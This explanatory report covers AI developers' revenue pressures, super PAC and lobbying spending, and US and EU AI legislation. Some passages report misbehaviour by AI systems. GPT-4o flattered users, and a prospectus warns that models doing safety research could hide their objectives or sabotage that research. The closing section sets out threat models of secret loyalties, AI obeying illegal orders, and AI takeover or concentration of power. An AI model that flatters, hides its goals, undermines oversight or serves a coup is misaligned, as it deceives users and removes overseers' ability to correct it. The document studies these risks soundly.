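If a billion users each brought in $10 a year from advertising, OpenAI would earn $10 billion a year, as much as its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Its explanation about access may also be true, since serving free users costs money.

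Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep its Claude chatbot free of advertising. The promise cost it much less than it would have cost OpenAI, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. Google is a more useful comparison, because it knows how to sell advertising better than almost any other company and was already showing ads alongside AI answers in search. Hassabis said in January that Google had no plans for ads in its Gemini app and that he was surprised OpenAI had moved so early. Google could afford to wait, so the need for revenue seems to have affected the timing of chatbot advertising.

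A chatbot can also bring in money by pleasing its users. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and users found that it praised even bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users who had tried it liked it.

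The flattery may have been an accident of training. People tend to rate agreement highly, so training a model on their ratings can make it flatter users, even if the laboratory has nothing to sell. But trusting users' reactions over the testers' doubts was a product decision. Users' reactions also shaped a product decision in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and then quickly restored the old model for paying customers who missed it. Some were emotionally attached to it, while others had built their work around it.

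The companion business depends on that attachment. Strauss and colleagues describe lawsuits accusing Character.AI of designing addictive bots that encouraged self-harm among teenagers, and note that Meta later allowed explicit romantic role-play with its own bots. Meta said the conversations journalists had reported were contrived and didn't represent normal use. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it benefits when people spend longer in its apps. It could also reasonably argue that many adults want such bots.

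Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its bots in November 2025. It gave up some of its audience only after it had been sued and while regulators were paying attention. This is decent evidence that the threat of liability can outweigh the value to a company of users' time.

### Using AI to build AI

Developers increasingly use their models to do AI research. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement or "closing the loop", each model designs and trains its successor without human help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

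Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that this is the core of its business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. The prospectus also warns investors about the dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes it as saying that Anthropic's models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". A model with the wrong goals could therefore undermine the research meant to detect those goals, or build weaknesses into later models. The prospectus adds that models have become better at hiding their objectives, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

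Anthropic strengthened the warning a week later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company now expected it might "imminently" reach that threshold. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026) adds that this forecast concerned future models, and that Anthropic thought no existing model had reached it. The company also admitted that it had previously failed to spot large accelerations in its research in time.

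Much of Anthropic's revenue depends on improving its models quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of it comes from models no more than six months old. Of the third quarter's $17 billion in revenue, that would be at least $13.6 billion. If a new model were delayed by six months, many customers would keep using the previous one, but some would leave if a competitor's was better, so Anthropic would lose only part of this revenue.

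Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on computing rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity booked years ahead. That spending, together with a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations, helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. A company trying to maximise that quarter's profit might have turned some customers away instead. The pressure on Anthropic seems to come more from growth and competition than from quarterly earnings.

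Money is only one possible reason for automating research. Many AI researchers have wanted to automate it for scientific reasons, and AI could also speed up safety research. OpenAI has a similar goal despite its much larger consumer business. In October 2025, Altman said it hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But both companies depend on outside investors, so comparing them can't separate investors' influence from researchers' ambitions.

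The prospectus is also hard to interpret as evidence because it both advertises Anthropic's shares and protects the company from investors who might later say it hid a risk. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics may see talk of imminent self-improvement as promotion. But Anthropic also said it doesn't intend to let Claude develop frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes possible, and it is considering a change to its safety policy that would keep people in charge. Nolan (2026) reported in June that the company also planned to discuss the subject with policymakers, researchers and civil society.

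If Anthropic kept that limit while a competitor removed people from the process and moved ahead, it would be strong evidence that commercial pressure doesn't always determine what companies do. So far the limit has put Anthropic at little disadvantage, because its models can't yet do the whole job.

### When companies gave up revenue or capability

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. It gave up some of the model's hacking skill to make misuse harder. Customers who wanted help with ordinary programming probably lost little. The change may also have made the model more acceptable to governments and foreign businesses.

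Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it couldn't screen users after release. Anthropic sells access to its models, so it can offer different versions to different customers. It gives approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research access to Claude Mythos 5.2, and sells everyone else the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic therefore loses only the business that the safeguards block or discourage. The restriction may even help sales, because calling a model too dangerous for general release is a memorable way to advertise its power.

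In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-owned companies, a decision that Amodei later said had cost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. If the figure was $300 million, it equalled about 6.5% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic cited national security, but it also feared that Chinese developers would use Claude's outputs to train competing models, so the decision protected its business as well. Anthropic also accepted a commercial risk when it refused certain military uses, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon.

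Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in AI. Anthropic's first act of caution may have been its most expensive, but the company did not know what the chance to be first was worth when it gave it up. It also had far fewer customers and suppliers to satisfy in 2022, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do now.

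A reputation for caution can also be worth money. The investment site inter.capital argues that Anthropic's legal structure and published safety research have made it the default choice for customers in finance, law, defence and healthcare. That is probably an exaggeration, but a bank does have reason to care how cautious its supplier is. Forgone revenue is therefore strongest as evidence when customers would never have noticed the danger and the company had no competitor to keep out. None of the recent cases clearly meets both conditions.

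### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside testers only days to examine new models, compared with several months in earlier cases. One person who had tested GPT-4 said they had had six months. People familiar with the tests blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated testing had made the work more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well.

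Automation could explain some of the cut in testing time, since a computer can run thousands of test questions overnight. It is a less convincing reason to spend less time looking for dangers that nobody has thought to include in a test. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. The length of a test is a poor measure of its quality, but the cut fits the prediction that developers rush when rivals are close.

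OpenAI also changed its written safety policy that month. The new version allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's. OpenAI has thus said directly that competitors' behaviour can affect its safety rules, though this doesn't mean it has used the exception.

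Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its original policy's unconditional promise to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. The new policy relied more on public safety plans and regular risk reports. Kaplan, one of the founders, told *Time* magazine that it didn't make sense to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. He denied that Anthropic had given in to market incentives, and described the change as a practical response to politics and the state of the science.

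Both statements can be true. A developer that cared only about safety might also refuse to stop alone if it thought stopping would leave less careful companies in the lead. But the same argument is convenient for a company that needs revenue from new models to pay its bills. Kaplan's explanation is good evidence of competition and weaker evidence of investors' influence, because he didn't say any shareholder or supplier had asked for the change.

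### Comparing developers with different funders

Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have built with government grants or what OpenAI would have built if it had kept relying on donations. The nearest substitute is to compare developers with different sources of funding.

| Developer | Who paid for its models | What it shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Investors, suppliers and business customers | Paid and free access to Claude |
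| Google | Google's other businesses | Access to Gemini, and the weights of some smaller models |
| DeepSeek, in its early years | Its founder's hedge fund | Model weights and detailed technical papers |
| Ai2, an American nonprofit | Mainly the fortune of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen | Weights, training data and code |
| Two Swiss technical universities | Mainly public money | Weights, training methods and code |

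All five built general-purpose language models, which suggests that private investors aren't the only people who favour this technology. They differ more clearly in scale and openness. Ai2 and the Swiss universities share enough for outsiders to study how their models were built, but neither has matched the leading companies' models. DeepSeek, which had a rich private backer, got much closer.

Even this comparison is flawed, because nonprofits and universities copy methods that companies paid to develop. If companies had spent the past decade on a different kind of AI, Ai2 might well have followed them. Money could therefore have shaped the whole field while leaving little difference between developers. Chinese and American developers also answer to different governments, so funding isn't the only difference between them.

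Comparing one developer before and after its funding changed avoids some of these problems. In February 2019, a month before it announced its for-profit company, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, citing the danger of misuse. In 2020, a year after it first took investors' money, it began selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model, which looks like a response to commercial pressure. OpenAI was probably already planning to raise money when it withheld GPT-2, so the timing doesn't show whether its secrecy began as a safety measure or a business plan.

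Another comparison is between researchers' output before and after they join a company. The Becker Friedman Institute, an economics centre at the University of Chicago, describes young AI researchers moving to large established firms, with a shift from open science towards patents. If the same person publishes less and patents more after joining a company, the employer is a more likely cause than the state of the technology. Some people may move because they already want to build products, so a careful study would have to compare those who moved with similar researchers who had company offers but stayed at their universities.

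## Records of lobbying and election spending

Companies can influence rules by funding election campaigns and lobbying officials, and American law requires public reports on both. The reports show who spent money and when, so they are better evidence of the spenders' aims than of whether they achieved them.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate.

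### The two networks

Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Public First, which started months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards.

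| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Nonprofit that can keep its donors secret | Build American AI | Public First Action |

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, later counted $75.8 million at the group's three super PACs. The rest may have been pledges or money for the group's nonprofit.

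Anthropic's role in Public First is harder to measure. WYSU (2026) reports that the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines". But Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections. Amodei separately gave Public First $1 million.

Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) nevertheless shows that Public First Action supplied about $15.4 million of the $20.7 million Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised by September. If Anthropic's condition held, that money came from donors the public can't identify. But a restricted gift can still help an election campaign indirectly, by paying for work the group would otherwise have funded itself. So it is fair to call the network Anthropic-backed, but nobody outside it knows how much Anthropic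 money paid for advertisements.

The $79 million does not include spending on state elections, although states have passed most of America's AI laws. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August that more than $20 million of AI money had gone into state races, mostly from Meta and Google. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the two companies jointly back a super PAC active in California legislative races.

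The total also leaves out direct gifts to candidates, which are much smaller. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists $108,887 from AI companies and executives to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats. Neither was in danger of losing his seat. Donors who give almost equally to both parties' leaders probably want access to whoever leads the House.

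### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a US House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which opposed him, and Public First, which supported him, both spent heavily on the race. Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, won with 39% of the vote.

News reports differ widely on how much the AI industry spent on this race. Sledge reports $21.3 million, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports $27 million. Sataua puts all outside spending at more than $40 million. Federal filings explain most of the differences.

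| Committee | Position on Bores | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First) | For | $15.0 million |
| You Can Push Back (Chris Larsen) | For | about $2.0 million |
| Dream NYC | For | about $1.8 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For | about $0.3 million |
| Think Big (Leading the Future) | Against | $8.2 million |

These add up to $27.3 million, which matches Rogelberg's total, and $19.1 million of that supported Bores. Sledge counted only the two main networks. In filings up to 1 December, those two come to $23.2 million, still $1.9 million above Sledge's figure, perhaps because committees had corrected or added to their reports. The total of more than $40 million includes groups with no link to AI. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave $10 million to support Lasher.

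Comparisons of the two committees' spending also depend on the date. Jobs and Democracy PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 10 June, gives a running total of $3.9 million for the race, so the committee spent about three-quarters of its $15 million in roughly the last two weeks. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) from the same day gives $6.5 million. These figures suggest that Bores was badly outspent, but the totals after the election suggest the opposite.

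"OpenAI against Anthropic" is a slightly misleading description of the contest. Larsen is a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Dream NYC got most of its early money from one Anthropic employee, Daniel Ziegler, who gave $290,000. By early June, OpenAI employees had made 21 donations totaling $57,500 to Bores's own campaign, while their company's president was helping to pay for attacks on him.

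### South Carolina and the general election

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point.

Its largest spending on a competitive race in November went to a losing candidate. American Mission and a super PAC that supports data centres, Building the Future, spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

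| Race | Candidate and party | AI backer | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Graham (R) | American Mission, Building the Future | $4.80 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Singer (R) | Defending Our Values | $0.86 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Flint (R) | American Mission | $0.59 million | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Moskowitz (D) | Think Big | $0.31 million | Won |
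| Nebraska, Senate | Ricketts (R) | Defending Our Values | $0.27 million | Won |

In Florida, the network that wants light AI rules backed the Democrat and the one that wants strong safeguards backed the Republican, so these results don't measure how voters feel about AI regulation. The advertisements don't help much either. In August, researchers who had collected more than 175 of them told the Arizona Capitol Times that most didn't mention AI as an issue.

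The networks' overall record looks much better than their record in the table. An article posted by the Office of Rep. Lieu reports that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed by the summer had won their primaries, and only one had lost. Most were probably going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how backing favourites raised the success rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake boasted of a 92% success rate. By White's count, its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

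According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, which it can spend on future races.

### Whether the money changed any result

Bores lost even though his supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future did, which suggests that advertising didn't decide the race. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who noticed that Leading the Future didn't celebrate the result and thought the group knew it wasn't responsible for the defeat.

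Lasher had other advantages. He was the favourite and had the support of Jerry Nadler, who was retiring from the seat. He also had stronger local backing, at least among donors. City & State (2026) found in February that 68% of his donations came from Manhattan, compared with 16% of Bores's.

The effect of the attacks is the difference between Bores's actual result and what he would have received without them. To use invented figures, suppose he would have received 34% if no AI group had taken part, ads for him added four points, and ads against him took away three. He would have finished with 35%, and both campaigns would have changed thousands of votes without changing who won.

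Political scientists have better ways to estimate such effects. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others. They found that contact and advertising persuaded almost nobody in general elections, although they could persuade voters in primaries. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, whose voters are similar but see different advertisements. They found that advertising had real effects, which were larger for less prominent offices than for president. AI groups may therefore have been sensible to put most of their money into House primaries, even if their best-known target was a poor choice.

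Graham lost on the night that Democrats won control of Congress, and Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats in important races. A fair test of the AI money's effect would compare Graham with Republican Senate candidates in similar states who had none behind them. If they lost as much ground as she did, the $4.8 million made little difference. If she did clearly worse, the money may have hurt her by giving Andrews a nickname to use.

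Even that would miss the effect on other politicians, which may be the main purpose of the spending. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google lobbyist who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these groups are partly "sending a signal to other politicians". A state legislator who saw $8 million of attacks on Bores might decide not to write an AI bill. The right test is to compare legislators the networks could plausibly threaten with similar ones who were retiring or had safe seats, before and after June 2026. If the threat works, the number of AI bills introduced by the first group should fall relative to the second.

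There is little early evidence that the spending has frightened politicians. Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and told the companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". In Utah, Doug Fiefia ran for the state Senate after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked the super PACs' money in his campaign and won. But both men chose to talk about AI, and there would be no record of a politician who quietly gave up on a bill.

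### What lobbyists disclose

Companies that lobby the US government report their spending every quarter. These are the totals for the last two full years.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| Nvidia | $0.6 million | about $4.9 million |
| Anthropic | $0.7 million | about $3.1 million |
| OpenAI | $1.8 million | about $3.0 million |

Meta's total covers child safety, competition law and everything else it lobbies on, so it can't be compared directly with the others. The growth in spending at the other three companies is more informative. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in the year Congress first seriously considered overriding state AI laws, and Nvidia's rose about eightfold while the government was deciding which chips the company could sell to China.

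Lobbying totals leave out grants to think tanks and most public advertising, and an employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying doesn't have to register. The totals also exclude Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action, which was more than six times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025.

In the European Union, companies declare their own lobbying costs in a public register. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the entries in October 2025 and found that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta spent the most, at about €10 million. These figures cover lobbying on all digital policy, not only AI. Both groups want stricter limits on corporate lobbying, but anyone can check their totals against the register.

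### Interviews and policy submissions

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines influence that spending records leave out. It draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. The experts mentioned these channels most often.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies influence which problems officials discuss | 15 |
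| Advocacy | They lobby and argue for particular rules | 13 |
| Academic capture | They fund or hire the researchers officials rely on | 10 |
| Information management | They control what officials can find out | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Officials defer to people they admire | 7 |
| Media capture | They influence news coverage | 7 |

Lobbying disclosures clearly show only the second channel. If the experts are right, OpenAI's lobbying spending of $3 million a year is a poor measure of its influence, because an official who has learned about AI mainly from OpenAI's staff may already agree with the company.

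The study counted how many of 17 experts mentioned each channel of influence, which doesn't measure how much the channel matters. A widely reported channel will come up often even if it rarely changes a law. The interviews are more useful for understanding what regulatory capture might lead to. The experts worried mainly about too little regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favor some goals too heavily over others. Public argument about capture more often concerns strict rules that keep newcomers out.

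Companies' written submissions are better evidence of what each one wants than their spending records. In early 2025 the White House invited comments on its plan for AI. OpenAI proposed that companies work voluntarily with the federal government in return for exemption from state laws. Google also asked the federal government to preempt state rules on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to tighten controls on chip exports and build up its ability to test models for national security risks. Meta, which was then releasing its model weights for free, defended open-weight models.

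The plan that the White House published in July 2025 included something that each company wanted. It encouraged open-weight models, proposed government evaluation of national security risks and stronger enforcement of export controls, and suggested sending less federal money to states with burdensome AI rules. Several of these ideas were already popular in the administration, so the plan isn't evidence that every company's lobbying succeeded. Better evidence of influence would be an unusual phrase or exemption that appears first in a company's submission and then in the law.

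### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down and take precautions against catastrophes such as attacks on power grids. The state could have sued a developer that failed to do so.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject and that engineers might leave California. In August 2024 Wiener dropped a planned state agency for frontier models, limited the state's power to sue before any harm had happened, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of "reasonable care". Anthropic, which had asked for much of this, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits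 probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it by a wide margin, but Newsom vetoed it that September.

This is good evidence that a developer can change a bill's text, but it is less clear that the industry caused the veto. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by cost instead of by how people used them, and some academics and members of Congress from his own party had made similar objections. Still, roughly as the theory of structural power predicts, he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

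Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency rules. He signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Shutting down a model | Developer must be able to | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
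| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Small developers | Exempt if training costs less than $100 million | Main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement shortly before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. OpenAI had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead, and the law does let companies use an equivalent federal process to report incidents.

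Companies that had fought SB 1047 accepted SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish documents that most of them already produced. Wiener may have weakened the bill to win their acceptance. But he also needed the signature of the governor, who had vetoed SB 1047, so he would have had to compromise even if no company had hired a lobbyist.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it went beyond requiring transparency. Bores's text would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar damage, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

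Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act on the bill. Technology companies and investors urged her to veto or weaken it, and she proposed replacing most of it with California's language. She signed the bill in December after the legislature agreed to amendments that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and limited the law to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The final law kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and created an office to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result.

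The amendments mostly went in the direction the industry wanted. Hochul had a good reason of her own to make them, since companies can follow one set of rules in two large states more easily than two different sets. She was also acting days after President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and New York would be less likely to face a court challenge alone if its law was close to California's.

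The campaign against Bores can explain little of this. Leading the Future named him as a target in November 2025, but most of its money arrived months after Hochul signed. If the spending affects legislation, the effect should appear in other states.

### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before general-purpose models were well known. The proposal regulated AI by use, with strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring or medical devices. After ChatGPT's release, the European Parliament wanted rules for the underlying models too.

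*Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk by default. The strongest resistance came later that year from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted developers to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising Mistral and held shares in it.

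The final law of 2024 was a compromise. It set separate rules for general-purpose models, as OpenAI had asked. All developers of these models must document them, with some exemptions for open-weight models. Developers of the most powerful models, which the law presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents. The three governments didn't get self-regulation alone, which would have suited Mistral better. Still, their attempt suggests that a small national champion can win over a government as effectively as a large American company with a far bigger lobbying budget.

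The next dispute was over when parts of the EU's AI Act would take effect. In July 2025, executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in important parts of the law. That November, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, which were due in August 2026. EU lawmakers have since postponed those rules to December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

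The companies' lobbying was one of several pressures that may have led to the delay. The US government had also been pressing for looser digital rules, and European leaders had been worried about falling behind economically since a 2024 report by Mario Draghi. The technical standards that companies needed to comply were late, and officials might have postponed the rules for that reason even without lobbying. The delay didn't cover the duties on general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. Frontier developers, which had the most to spend on lobbying, therefore gained less from it than the banks, manufacturers and software firms that use AI.

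### Preemption in Congress

Federal preemption of state AI laws is the clearest test of the political influence of the industry's money, because companies and investors have openly said they want it. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a single national framework as the AI super PACs' consistent goal. The industry argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow development and help China.

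In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies supported the idea, while Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*. In July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but failed.

Leading the Future began after the Senate vote, so its spending can't have influenced the result. The opposition was unusually broad. Republican governors didn't want to lose their states' powers, state attorneys general of both parties objected, and campaigners feared losing laws that protect children and musicians. Many senators had reasons to vote no that were unrelated to frontier models.

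Trump's December 2025 executive order gave the industry part of what it wanted by setting up a task force to sue states and threatening some of their broadband funding. But an executive order can't override a state law by itself, and the California and New York laws still stand.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a federal regulator and let the government block dangerous models. Schiff's would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That month, *Transformer* reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three would override stronger state laws.

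More than a year of record spending hasn't produced preemption, and the leading bills have moved in the opposite direction. The industry may still have gained something, because none of these bills is law. Sledge pointed out in The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) that it can be "just as good to have a few people who can stop regulation". A few allies in safe seats could be enough to hold up a bill in committee. But Congress often fails to pass technology laws, so another year without one wouldn't show that the spending on these allies had worked.

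### Whether safety rules shut out rivals

Anthropic's critics instead complain that it asks for regulation because regulation would hurt its competitors. Sacks accused the company in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Citation Needed also notes the suspicion that the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business.

The state laws give this charge limited support. Both exempt developers below $500 million in revenue from their main duties. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a startup with $50 million in revenue pays nothing, a company that has just crossed the threshold pays 1% of its revenue, and Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, pays less than 0.01%. The burden is proportionally heavier for a growing company than for a very large one, but it would hardly keep a serious competitor out of a market where training a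 model can cost billions. Opponents of SB 1047 had a better case, because some feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they could be sued for what others did with them.

A rule can favour a company without excluding anyone. SB 53 turned practices that Anthropic already followed into legal duties, so it required little change from Anthropic and obliged less careful rivals to catch up. Either safety or profit alone would give Anthropic a reason to want that. The charge of self-interest is strongest on chip exports. Anthropic has campaigned for strict controls, which directly hold back Chinese developers whose cheap models compete with its own. It gives national security as the reason, and many officials with no stake in the company agree.

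OpenAI's history does not fit well with the claim that it sought regulation to keep rivals out. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". If he had wanted licences to keep rivals out, he would have had more reason to want them in 2025, when many more companies had caught up. He may have decided that licences would slow OpenAI too, or adjusted to a new administration that disliked regulation.

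Anthropic's accusers also have interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that would rather avoid safety rules, and OpenAI would save money if it had only one set of rules to follow. On the other side, Larsen owns part of Anthropic and paid to support Bores. The charge against Anthropic would be stronger if the company had argued for rules that were especially hard on newcomers. In California, it instead asked Wiener to drop the new agency and narrow the state's power to sue, changes that made the bill less demanding for every developer it covered, including Anthropic.

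## Disputes between AI companies and governments

Lobbying and election spending are ordinary kinds of business influence, and officials still make the decisions. Some researchers think advanced AI could eventually give the people who run a company or government that controls it far more power than lobbying and election spending do.

### How AI could concentrate political power

Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce the wealth that governments tax. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler has to back down. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could remove this check in four steps.

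1. AI becomes good enough to do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers.
2. A leader replaces many of them with AI, perhaps for ordinary reasons such as cost.
3. The AI systems obey the leader even when an order is illegal.
4. The leader seizes power, and the people who might once have refused to help no longer matter.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which a small group could get AI to serve it.

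| Danger | How it could happen | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A president or chief executive deploys AI that obeys them personally | AI in government and the military must obey the law, and no single official controls it |
| Secret loyalty | Someone trains a model to serve them and hides this from everyone else | Independent experts inspect models and how developers trained them |
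| Exclusive access | A few people use the best model for hacking or weapons design before anyone else has it | Developers monitor internal use and share access with several independent bodies |

Secret loyalties in AI models become more dangerous if AI designs its own successors, because a model could pass its loyalty on to them. A company that sold such models to an army could gain control of the army's weapons. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter adds that a human coup could make it easier for AI to take over, because the plotters would have to rely on their AI to seize power and would have few people to keep it in check.

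*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a similar outcome could occur without any plot, even if every model did exactly what its owner wanted. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Competition pushes companies and countries to replace people with AI wherever AI is cheaper or better. As people earn a smaller share of income, they lose bargaining power. AI owners can then use their wealth to influence laws and culture, which makes the change harder to reverse.

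Taxes show how the loss of leverage would work. Individual income and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue in 2024, although some of that was tax on investment income. The figures below are invented.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from workers | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Taxes from AI companies | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Share of revenue that comes from workers | 80% | 5% |

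Before automation, a general strike would ruin the government. After automation, the government would hardly notice one, but it would depend on AI companies for 95% of its revenue. The companies could exploit that dependence unless the government could take over their data centres by force. On this argument, ordinary people would lose power, but either companies or governments could gain it.

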